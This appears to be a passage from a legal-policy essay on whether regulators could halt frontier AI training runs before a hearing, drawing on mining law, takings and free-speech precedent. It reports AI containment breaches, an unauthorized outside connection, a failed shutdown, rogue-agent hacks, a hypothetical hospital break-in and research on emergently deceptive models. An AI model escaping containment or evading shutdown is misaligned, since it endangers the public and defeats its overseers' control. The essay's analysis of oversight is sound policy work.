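Suppose a model has become dangerously capable but has not escaped. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety policy. Astra was the first model the company had placed at that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model that meets the threshold can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

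A model might reach the same level halfway through training, on computers with no internet connection, when moving it to a more secure cluster would take four weeks. This situation resembles a full dam that seems sound. A mine inspector would ask an engineer how long the dam will hold, but nobody can give a comparable answer about the model.

If containment has a 1 percent chance of failing each week, the chance over four weeks is about 4 percent. At 10 percent a week, it is about 34 percent. Many people might accept the lower risk for a month but few would accept the higher one, so the rational-person test depends almost entirely on a number that the inspector would have to guess. A containment failure also doesn't always hurt anyone. In the September breach, the model contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question, according to TechSpot.

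The developer's record would make the guess less arbitrary. OpenAI's containment failed in July and again in September, after the company had spent weeks strengthening it. An inspector who knew this could reasonably expect another failure within about a month. If a developer's strongest models had tried for weeks to break out and failed, the developer would have good evidence against such a prediction. Whether this run meets the test therefore depends more on the evidence about its containment than on how capable the model is.

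A notice with a deadline would usually suit this case better than an immediate closure. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk when a model reaches a Critical threshold during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. It also commits the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls, according to Fortune (2026). This commitment is voluntary in the United States, although Fortune notes that the European Union's AI Act requires frontier developers to have such a policy.

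If Congress made such a duty binding, an inspector could check whether the safeguards were in place without forecasting anything. A developer that missed the deadline would face closure for missing it. Most mines that receive cessation orders are closed for the same reason. The inspector could also limit the order to certain uses. In August, OpenAI allowed the Astra training and testing that met its strictest security requirements and left a significant number of other jobs paused.

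### A run that is merely large

The weakest case for an immediate order is a run that has passed a compute threshold, such as the 10^26 operations in some of the bills, while tests show nothing alarming and the model has no way to escape. The inspector can probably verify the size of the run more easily than the facts in the cases of the hospital breach or the contained model. But the inspector can't tell from size alone what harm the model could do, to whom, or how soon.

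An order based only on a training run's size would also have no natural end, because the developer would have nothing to abate. A developer can close a network route or move a model to a safer cluster, but it cannot undo computation it has already performed except by deleting the model.

A training run's large size is a good reason to inspect it, just as a dam's is. An inspector who found weak containment could then act on that finding.

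Congress could try to make an unlicensed run meet the test by copying OSM's rule on unpermitted mining, which treats the lack of a valid permit as proof of significant, imminent environmental harm. Training above the threshold without a license would then count as imminent harm, and the inspector would need to establish only the run's size and whether the developer had a license. The remedy would also be clear, since the developer could apply for a license. The mining rule's exceptions would adapt well too. They would protect a developer that had applied for a renewal on time, or one that had lawfully started its run before it needed a license.

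Such a rule would produce few factual mistakes, and a prior hearing would add little if the developer plainly had no license. Most disputes would be about how to count operations. A company might claim that two runs of 6 × 10^25 operations were separate projects, even though the second continued from the first one's checkpoint. Regulators would need a rule for when to combine runs, and in *Jaward*, OSM had trouble with a similar rule for small mines.

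The constitutional argument for presuming that an unlicensed training run poses an imminent danger is weaker than it looks. OSM's presumption about unpermitted mining has some basis in experience, because digging without a drainage plan tends to foul streams. Computation does no comparable damage to the neighbors. Justice Marshall allowed closure before a hearing because officials sometimes have to act swiftly. If a judge asked why a two-day hearing would have come too late for a particular unlicensed run, the official might have no answer except that the regulation presumes danger. *Hodel* offers little support, because the Court did not consider a presumption of this kind and OSM issued the current rules in 1982, a year after the decision.

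Congress could spare officials from having to claim that a training run is an imminent danger by defining what the developer is entitled to. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examined approval rules for AI, including rules requiring permission before training. They considered the due process concerns negligible, but advised regulators to make clear what "entitlement" a developer has to develop a model and when it begins. If the right to train above a threshold began only with a license, a developer without one would have much less to lose from a halt, and could have its hearing when it applied for one. Officials could then halt the run because it was unlicensed, whether or not it was dangerous.

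This would require a licensing system, which the executive order of June 2026 expressly did not create. Mark and Scher suggest requiring developers to build in accident prevention, such as keeping a model off outside networks and preventing anyone from removing its parameters. If licensing required an approved containment plan, an inspector could enforce it before a model escaped.

### The price of a mistaken halt

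Even a halt of a few days is expensive. For illustration, if a run uses 100,000 chips and each would rent for $2 an hour, the chips cost $4.8 million a day.

| Length of halt | Rent on all the chips | Rent if other work takes up 85 percent of them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | $24 million | $3.6 million |
| 7 days, the usual limit for an answer on temporary relief | $34 million | $5 million |
| 30 days, when an order lapses without an informal hearing | $144 million | $22 million |
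| 6 weeks, roughly the time for expedited formal review | $202 million | $30 million |

The last column uses OpenAI's experience with Astra. In the week after the company restricted the model in August, the chips allocated to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2 percent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent as researchers found other uses for the chips. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the increase made up for about 85 percent of the decline.

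The true cost of halting one run is probably between the figures in the two columns. The substitute work is presumably worth less to the company than the run, or the company would already have been using the chips for it. If an inspector halted all of a developer's frontier runs, there might be little substitute work to do, and the full rent would be a better estimate of the cost.

A developer that wins its case can resume from a checkpoint and lose only the computation since the last save, whereas Paramount permanently lost its flooded coal. Checkpoints help less when a halt was justified. TechSpot reports that OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved in the September breach and planned a new run with better alignment. Some of what it had spent on that model was therefore wasted. After a mistaken halt, a developer would have no such reason to start over.

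The developer cannot recover the lost time, though. If an inspector wrongly stops one company's training run for six weeks and a rival releases a comparable model in the meantime, the customers who switch may not come back. OpenAI acknowledged that its security work over the summer caused "great cost and delays" to its research but did not quantify them. Anthropic also slowed down, with a partial pause reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), but an order aimed at one developer would not slow its rivals.

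Judge Williams worried about small mining companies that could fail after losing a day's work. The largest AI developers would survive such a loss, but a start-up that had borrowed to rent chips for a single run might not, especially if its lease ended before the hearing.

An inspector can weigh these sums against the harm an order is meant to prevent. Suppose a cyberattack would cause $1 billion in property damage, the level at which the FRONTIER Act would treat a risk as catastrophic. Counting only the full rent, a five-day halt is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of the attack by at least 2.4 percentage points. A six-week halt has to lower it by 20 points. The required reduction would be much smaller if the attack would also kill people, and larger if the count included the developer's delay against rivals. Either way, an inspector can justify a short halt on much weaker evidence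 than a long one, so the speed of review matters a great deal.

### Whether the mining deadlines would be prompt enough

For a run planned to last 90 days, a week's wait for a decision on temporary relief would use up about 8 percent of the schedule, and six weeks of expedited review would use up nearly half. After *Hodel*, a court would probably accept both delays, especially since a developer can resume the run from a checkpoint, which makes waiting less destructive than it was for Paramount.

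The five-day deadline for temporary relief might be too short for anyone to learn much. OpenAI had full access to its own systems and still took eleven days to investigate the September breach, add safeguards and resume. A judge who had never seen the systems would have about half that time. Under the mining rules, the developer would also have to show that it would probably win and that resuming would not endanger the public. In many cases the judge would quickly deny relief.

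Sometimes a developer can find out whether a model is safe only by running it. After the July breach, OpenAI used smaller training runs and evaluations to decide whether its largest run could go ahead. If an order prohibited all use of the halted model, the developer could not gather the evidence it needed to get the order lifted. A statute copied from the mining law should let the inspector permit tests in a sealed environment, as OSM's rules let protective work continue at a closed mine.

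Mark and Scher raise a different timing problem, that an agency's ordinary procedures may be too slow for AI. Their concern is rulemaking rather than judicial review of an order, but if OSM's counterpart for AI took two years to define a dangerous capability, inspectors could end up applying a definition written for much weaker models.

### Whether anyone can write an objective test

Skeptics can argue that forecasts of AI harm are too uncertain to support a finding of imminent danger. Waste dams have failed before, and engineers know a good deal about why. Training runs have no comparable history, so the risk from the contained model could be 4 percent or 34 percent. An inspector's finding would be largely a guess, and a judge would have no firmer basis for overturning it. Williams's complaint about inspectors' discretion would therefore be stronger for training runs than for mines.

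Experts can disagree even about a finished model they are free to test, as the government and Anthropic did over Fable 5 in June. Rozenshtein called the resulting directive a "standardless export letter."

But the law has never required officials to forecast precisely before they act. The Supreme Court accepted "unsafe or unfit" management as grounds for taking over a savings association, and OpenAI's description of a Critical cyber capability is much more specific. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is also evidence that a company can give technical staff a written trigger to apply under pressure, although the failed shutdown in September shows that having one is not enough.

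Congress could base the trigger on events instead of predictions. For example, the law could require an inspector to stop a run if a model that can execute code has made an unauthorized connection outside the listed boundary and the developer cannot show within an hour that it has closed the route. The inspector could use network logs to determine whether the connection had occurred, and the developer would know exactly what it had to prove.

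A trigger like this could have covered the September breach within hours. The mining law's test probably would not have covered it, because asking an outside chatbot a question injures nobody. The trigger may be too broad, because it would also halt a run over a harmless connection by a weak model. Congress could narrow it to models that have crossed a written capability threshold. The narrower trigger would cover the hospital case if the model had crossed the threshold, and the contained model as soon as its containment failed. It would not cover a run just because the run was large.

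The argument for an objective test is therefore fairly strong when an inspector can point to something that has already gone wrong, but weak when the inspector must predict a failure. This will not satisfy people who fear a sudden loss of control. Mark and Scher warn that reacting after the fact may be too late once a system surpasses human intelligence. If the first escape could itself be the catastrophe, an order triggered by an escape will not help, and Congress would have to require developers to prove that their containment works before the run begins.

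## Speech and compensation: where a ruling about property stops

*Hodel* is probably the closest precedent for ordering a training run to stop at once, because it is the only one of these cases that combines a continuing industrial operation, a prediction of harm to outsiders, and an order given by an official on site. Other emergency rulings are better guides to some situations. The 1908 case on spoiled food is closer to one where officials want a finished model destroyed, since Chicago wanted to destroy the food, not pause a business. The misbranded vitamins in *Ewing* are more like a model already on sale, which senior officials might go to court to withdraw. The savings association in *Fahey* resembles an AI developer in that most of the evidence is in its records and a conservator can keep the business running. Cases on drivers' licenses are more useful if a specific event would trigger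 the order to stop. In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), which Marshall also cited, the Supreme Court let Massachusetts suspend a license before a hearing because the driver had refused a breath test. License cases would also be the best guide if Congress licensed training, but the government does not always win them. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), as Mark and Scher explain, the Court required Georgia to hold a hearing on an uninsured driver's possible fault before suspending his license.

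None of these rulings was based on free speech. *Ewing*, the source of Marshall's condition that only property rights be at stake, came close to being a speech case because the officials had objected to a sales booklet. But the Court did not protect ordinary advertising as speech until 1976, so a free speech claim would have helped the vitamin distributor little. An AI developer would have a better chance of arguing that a halt restricts more than its property.

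### Whether training a model is speech

The AI company xAI made a version of this argument in April 2026, when it sued to block a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. It called developing a model an "expressive act," according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* reports that the claim covered every choice the company makes in developing its Grok model, starting with the selection of training data. The argument has some force, because someone who picks the texts for an anthology expresses a judgment even though other people wrote them. Developers also pick texts, and they decide which answers to reward.

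The opposing argument is that training is conduct, or the making of a tool. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss. They doubt that it protects a model's weights, because these instruct a machine and nobody uses them to express ideas to other people. They compare a model to a skyscraper, which has functional parts such as elevator shafts and fire exits even though its plans communicate ideas between architects and engineers. On this view a halt is fairly easy to defend, because it stops a computation and leaves the developer free to publish and discuss its methods.

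A developer could reply that a language model's function is to produce language, so function and expression are harder to separate than they are in a building. Mark and Scher themselves think the First Amendment probably protects what people write with a model's help, partly because readers have a right to receive it. Although an unfinished model has no readers, the government could hardly stop a newspaper from printing its first edition on the ground that nobody had read it yet.

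Lower courts have mostly taken a middle position on whether the First Amendment protects computer code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a license to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. The trial court treated the source code, which people can read, as speech. The Ninth Circuit did not extend this protection to object code, the version meant for machines, and the case set no binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that courts should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. Courts have since upheld controls on software that simulates nuclear reactions and on software for making untraceable guns. Mark and Scher attribute such rulings to the government's interest in what the software does, not to a consensus that software falls outside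 the First Amendment.

The lawsuits of 2026 have not settled the question. In Colorado, a magistrate judge paused enforcement of the state's AI law after xAI, the state and the US Justice Department jointly asked to suspend the deadlines, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. The pause did not decide the speech claim. On May 14, the governor signed a narrower replacement law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The new law may make some or all of xAI's claims moot, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

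xAI also sued over a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. On March 4, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, recount. He treated the summaries as commercial speech, which gets less protection than most speech, but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. Its appeal was still pending in June.

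The California case is about what a developer must publish, not whether it may train, but it is relevant to the evidence an inspector would need. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask companies for facts rather than judgments. The Ninth Circuit has blocked a law that made online services report on the risks they posed to children, because it required them to give opinions about harmful content. Congress would therefore take less legal risk by giving an inspector access to network logs than by making a developer publish its opinion of how dangerous its model is.

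A court would probably treat a halt over a model's dangerous behavior as regulation of conduct. But the Supreme Court had never decided whether software is speech when Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, and they advise lawmakers to assume that AI gets a high level of protection.

### Prior restraint

If training counts as speech, stopping it before a hearing becomes much harder. A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume such orders are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart would have required proof that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage." A mine inspector needs only a reasonable expectation of harm, so most mine closures would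 fail Stewart's test.

The government has occasionally met this standard. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order. Even in that case, the order came from a judge rather than an inspector, and Mark and Scher note that the government had direct evidence of what the bomb could do.

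Licensing schemes are a milder kind of prior restraint, and the leading case on them is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A Baltimore theater operator had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the state's procedure could suppress a lawful film for too long. Justice William Brennan reasoned that a censor's job is to censor, so a censor may care less about free expression than a court would. He required the censor to approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed time. In court, the censor had to prove that the film was unprotected, and the court had to decide promptly.

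| | *Freedman* | Surface Mining Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must go to court | The government | The operator, after the Interior Department has refused relief |
| Who must persuade | The government | The operator |
| When a court first considers the order | Within a short, fixed time | After the department's answer, due within five days, and with no deadline for the court |
| How long the restraint can last without a court's approval | Only briefly | Until abatement, or 30 days if OSM holds no informal hearing |

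The mining timetable falls short in every row. Much of the gap comes from who has to act rather than how quickly. In a 1971 case on imported photographs, the Court allowed customs officials 14 days to start a lawsuit and the trial court 60 days to finish it, which is slower than expedited review of a closed mine. But the government had to start the lawsuit, and the importer did not have to persuade anyone that the photographs were lawful.

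The FRONTIER Act would come closer than the mining law to meeting *Freedman*'s requirement on the burden of proof, but would fall further short of the case's requirement on access to a court.

A permit system could face the same objection. The bill from Sanders and Casar would let a new department decide who may work on "advanced" AI and redefine "advanced" as the technology develops, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). The Supreme Court distrusts licensing laws that give officials unlimited discretion over speech. If training is only conduct, that discretion is much less of a constitutional problem.

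Congress could remove most of the doubt by requiring the government to file in court within, say, three days of halting a run, and to bear the burden of proof there. The order could stay in force in the meantime. The judge would have little evidence so early, but could allow a short extension and then require the government to make a fuller case.

### Halts aimed at danger and halts aimed at content

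In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a city could require permits for large events in its parks without the *Freedman* safeguards, because the rules did not depend on what anyone would say. Courts uphold a content-neutral rule like this if it is substantially related to an important government interest. A rule based on content must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test called strict scrutiny that few laws pass.

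If an official halts a run because the model has broken into a hospital's network, the reason for the order does not depend on any idea the model might express, and it would be the same if the model produced no readable text. A court would probably treat the order as a regulation of conduct, or at most as a content-neutral restriction on speech, and *Hodel* would remain a good guide.

Suppose the official halts a run because the model is learning to argue against the administration's immigration policy. *Hodel* would not help the government defend that order. Even if the developer got a hearing the same afternoon, the order would almost certainly be unconstitutional, because the official objects to the content of the model's output.

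A halt is harder to classify when the concern is that a model can explain how to make a biological weapon, because the danger is physical but comes from text that someone reads. Mark and Scher think these instructions would count as speech, so the government would have to pass strict scrutiny. They expect the government could do so, citing *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government prohibit a group from training designated terrorist organizations in conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent.

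*Holder* is good evidence that preventing such weapons is a compelling interest. It is weaker support for letting one official act before a hearing, because Congress had passed the prohibition and the group challenged it in court before anyone was prosecuted. An official could lower the risk of losing in court by halting only the part of the run that involves biology, or by letting the run continue in a sealed environment where nobody outside can get the answers.

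The conditions for restarting a training run could also raise a speech problem. Requiring a developer to close a network route would not affect the model's opinions, but requiring it to retrain the model might, because training has side effects that nobody fully understands. Mark and Scher cite research in which models trained to write insecure code also became malicious and deceptive in unrelated conversations. Safety training could similarly change what a model says about politics. An order to rewrite the document that sets out the model's values would be riskier still. Frazier (2026) warns in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that regulating the contents of such documents runs into the First Amendment.

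An official could also give a safety reason for an order that is really about speech. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, argues that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and so endangers protected expression. If Commerce halted a training run by a company that had criticized the president, but ignored the same breach at a friendlier rival, the company would have a strong argument that the safety reason was a pretext, and it might also claim unequal treatment. Mark and Scher describe a village that demanded a 33-foot easement from one homeowner before connecting her to the water supply, but only 15 feet from her neighbors. The Supreme Court let her sue even though she belonged to no group that the law specially protects. A statute that required an official to name the connection, the time and the affected computers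 would make a pretext easier to expose.

### When stopping a business requires payment

The Fifth Amendment also bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Hodel*, the U.S. Supreme Court left mine operators free to argue later that the Act had taken particular parcels of land. The Court added that even a taking would be constitutional as long as compensation was available. A developer with a good takings claim should therefore expect compensation afterwards rather than an order lifting the halt.

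Courts usually decide these claims by weighing the economic impact on the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. Two Supreme Court cases about land deal with temporary restrictions. In *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), a flood had destroyed a church's camp and the county had barred rebuilding. The Court held that if a regulation takes all use of a property, the government must pay for the time the regulation was in force, even if the government later repeals it. The Court did not decide whether the county had taken any property. A California court later held that it had not, partly because the rule protected people from floods.

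*Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) concerned a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe while planners studied how to protect the water. The landowners argued that a total ban was automatically a taking for as long as it lasted. The Court disagreed, because the land would recover its value once the ban ended. It held that courts should decide such claims by the ordinary weighing of factors, but suggested that a ban of more than a year deserves special skepticism.

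A halt of five days or six weeks is far shorter. Slow review probably would not change the result either. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Appolo Fuels, Inc. v. United States* (2004) describes a case about land that OSM had declared unsuitable for mining, in which the Federal Circuit held that the agency's delay was not extraordinary enough to be a temporary taking.

A developer would have a better argument against a halt that officials kept renewing. Land at Lake Tahoe is still valuable after 32 months, but a half-trained model might be worth almost nothing by then because rivals would have overtaken it. But the Court wrote in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) that owners of personal property, unlike owners of land, should expect that new regulation might make it worthless, and chips and model weights are personal property.

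### No right to endanger the public

The government has an even stronger defense if the danger was real. In the Federal Circuit's *M & J Coal Company v. United States* (1995), the company whose mining had cracked the ground under people's homes sought payment for the coal it had to leave behind. It had a state permit, and some of its mining rights came from deeds, signed between 1904 and 1920, in which landowners gave up any claim for damage to the surface. The court held that neither the deeds nor the permit gave the company a right to endanger the public. Because the company never had that right, the government had taken nothing from it, and the court did not need to weigh its losses.

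In the hospital example, this would defeat a developer's claim for the cost of the halt, because a developer has no right to run a model that is breaking into other people's computers, no matter how much the developer spent on chips.

The argument fails if the halt was a mistake, because a developer whose model was safely contained was not endangering anyone. The order against M & J was not a mistake. An Interior Department judge thought OSM would have been "grossly remiss" not to issue it. Because the company did not challenge the department's final decision in court, the Federal Circuit would not reconsider whether the order was valid. A developer who thinks a halt was a mistake should therefore get it overturned before seeking payment.

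A claim for compensation would then face the ordinary weighing of factors, and the Federal Circuit's *Rith Energy, Inc. v. United States* (2001) suggests how a court might measure the loss. Rith bought two coal leases in Tennessee for about $33,500. OSM suspended its permit after new soil samples showed a much greater risk of acid drainage into an aquifer that supplied drinking water. By then Rith had mined only 35,700 of the 250,000 tons of coal it had hoped to get from the permitted area, but it had made about $500,000. Rith wanted the court to count only the coal it could no longer mine, but the court looked at the whole period of the permit and found that Rith had not lost all the value of its leases. A court that took this approach to AI would compare a six-week halt with the value of the whole training project, so the loss would look much smaller.

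Rith also lost because it bought the leases eight years after Congress passed the Surface Mining Act, so it could not reasonably have expected to mine without such limits. AI developers are in a better position on this point, at least for now, because a company that bought chips before Congress created any power to halt training could say it had no warning. Its argument would weaken with each run it started after the law passed, and its own published promise to stop dangerous development would count against it. However, the Supreme Court held in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island*, two months after the *Rith* decision, that buying property after a law passes does not automatically defeat a claim.

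A developer would probably get no compensation under the Constitution for a short halt that turned out to be mistaken, even if the halt cost it tens of millions of dollars.

### Paying for mistaken halts

Congress could promise payment anyway, and the main argument for doing so is fairness. The Supreme Court has said the Takings Clause is meant to keep the government from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens." If the public benefits when officials act quickly on incomplete evidence, it could reasonably pay when they are wrong.

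Federal mine safety law already requires payment when a mine is closed, but the operator pays it to the miners. Section 111 of the Mine Act, which Ruth Bader Ginsburg interpreted as a federal appeals judge, makes the operator pay miners idled by a federal order for the rest of their shift, even if the operator later gets the order overturned. A mistaken order therefore adds to the company's losses, and under this rule the government pays nothing.

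The likely effect on regulators depends on how Congress defines a mistake. Suppose an official believes a run has a 10 percent chance of leading to a $1 billion cyberattack, and that a five-day halt costing $24 million in chip rent would prevent it. The halt would avoid $100 million of damage on average, so it is well worth ordering. But nine times out of ten, there would have been no attack even without the halt. If the agency had to pay for the halt in those cases, it would pay an average of $21.6 million per halt, while hospitals and banks got the benefit. An agency with a limited budget would soon stop ordering halts that the public needed.

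The statute should therefore compensate the developer only when a reviewer finds that the evidence did not justify the order, for example because the network route the official feared had never existed. It could cover honest mistakes as well as careless ones, since the developer loses the same amount either way. Paying from the Treasury instead of the agency's budget would make officials less timid, but it would also give them less reason to be careful, so Congress might charge the agency a small share.

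Payment could also make some officials more willing to act. The cost of a closure can deter them, as Judge Williams thought it had at the mine that polluted the Powell River. An official who fears bankrupting a start-up over a false alarm might halt its only run sooner if the company could recover its costs. The government would also have a good reason to hold the hearing quickly, because the possible bill would grow every day.

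The promise could be abused, because a developer that kept poor logs would be more likely to cause a false alarm and would then be compensated for it. Congress could refuse payment to any developer that had not kept the required records or had withheld them from the inspector, since officials need that evidence to avoid mistakes.
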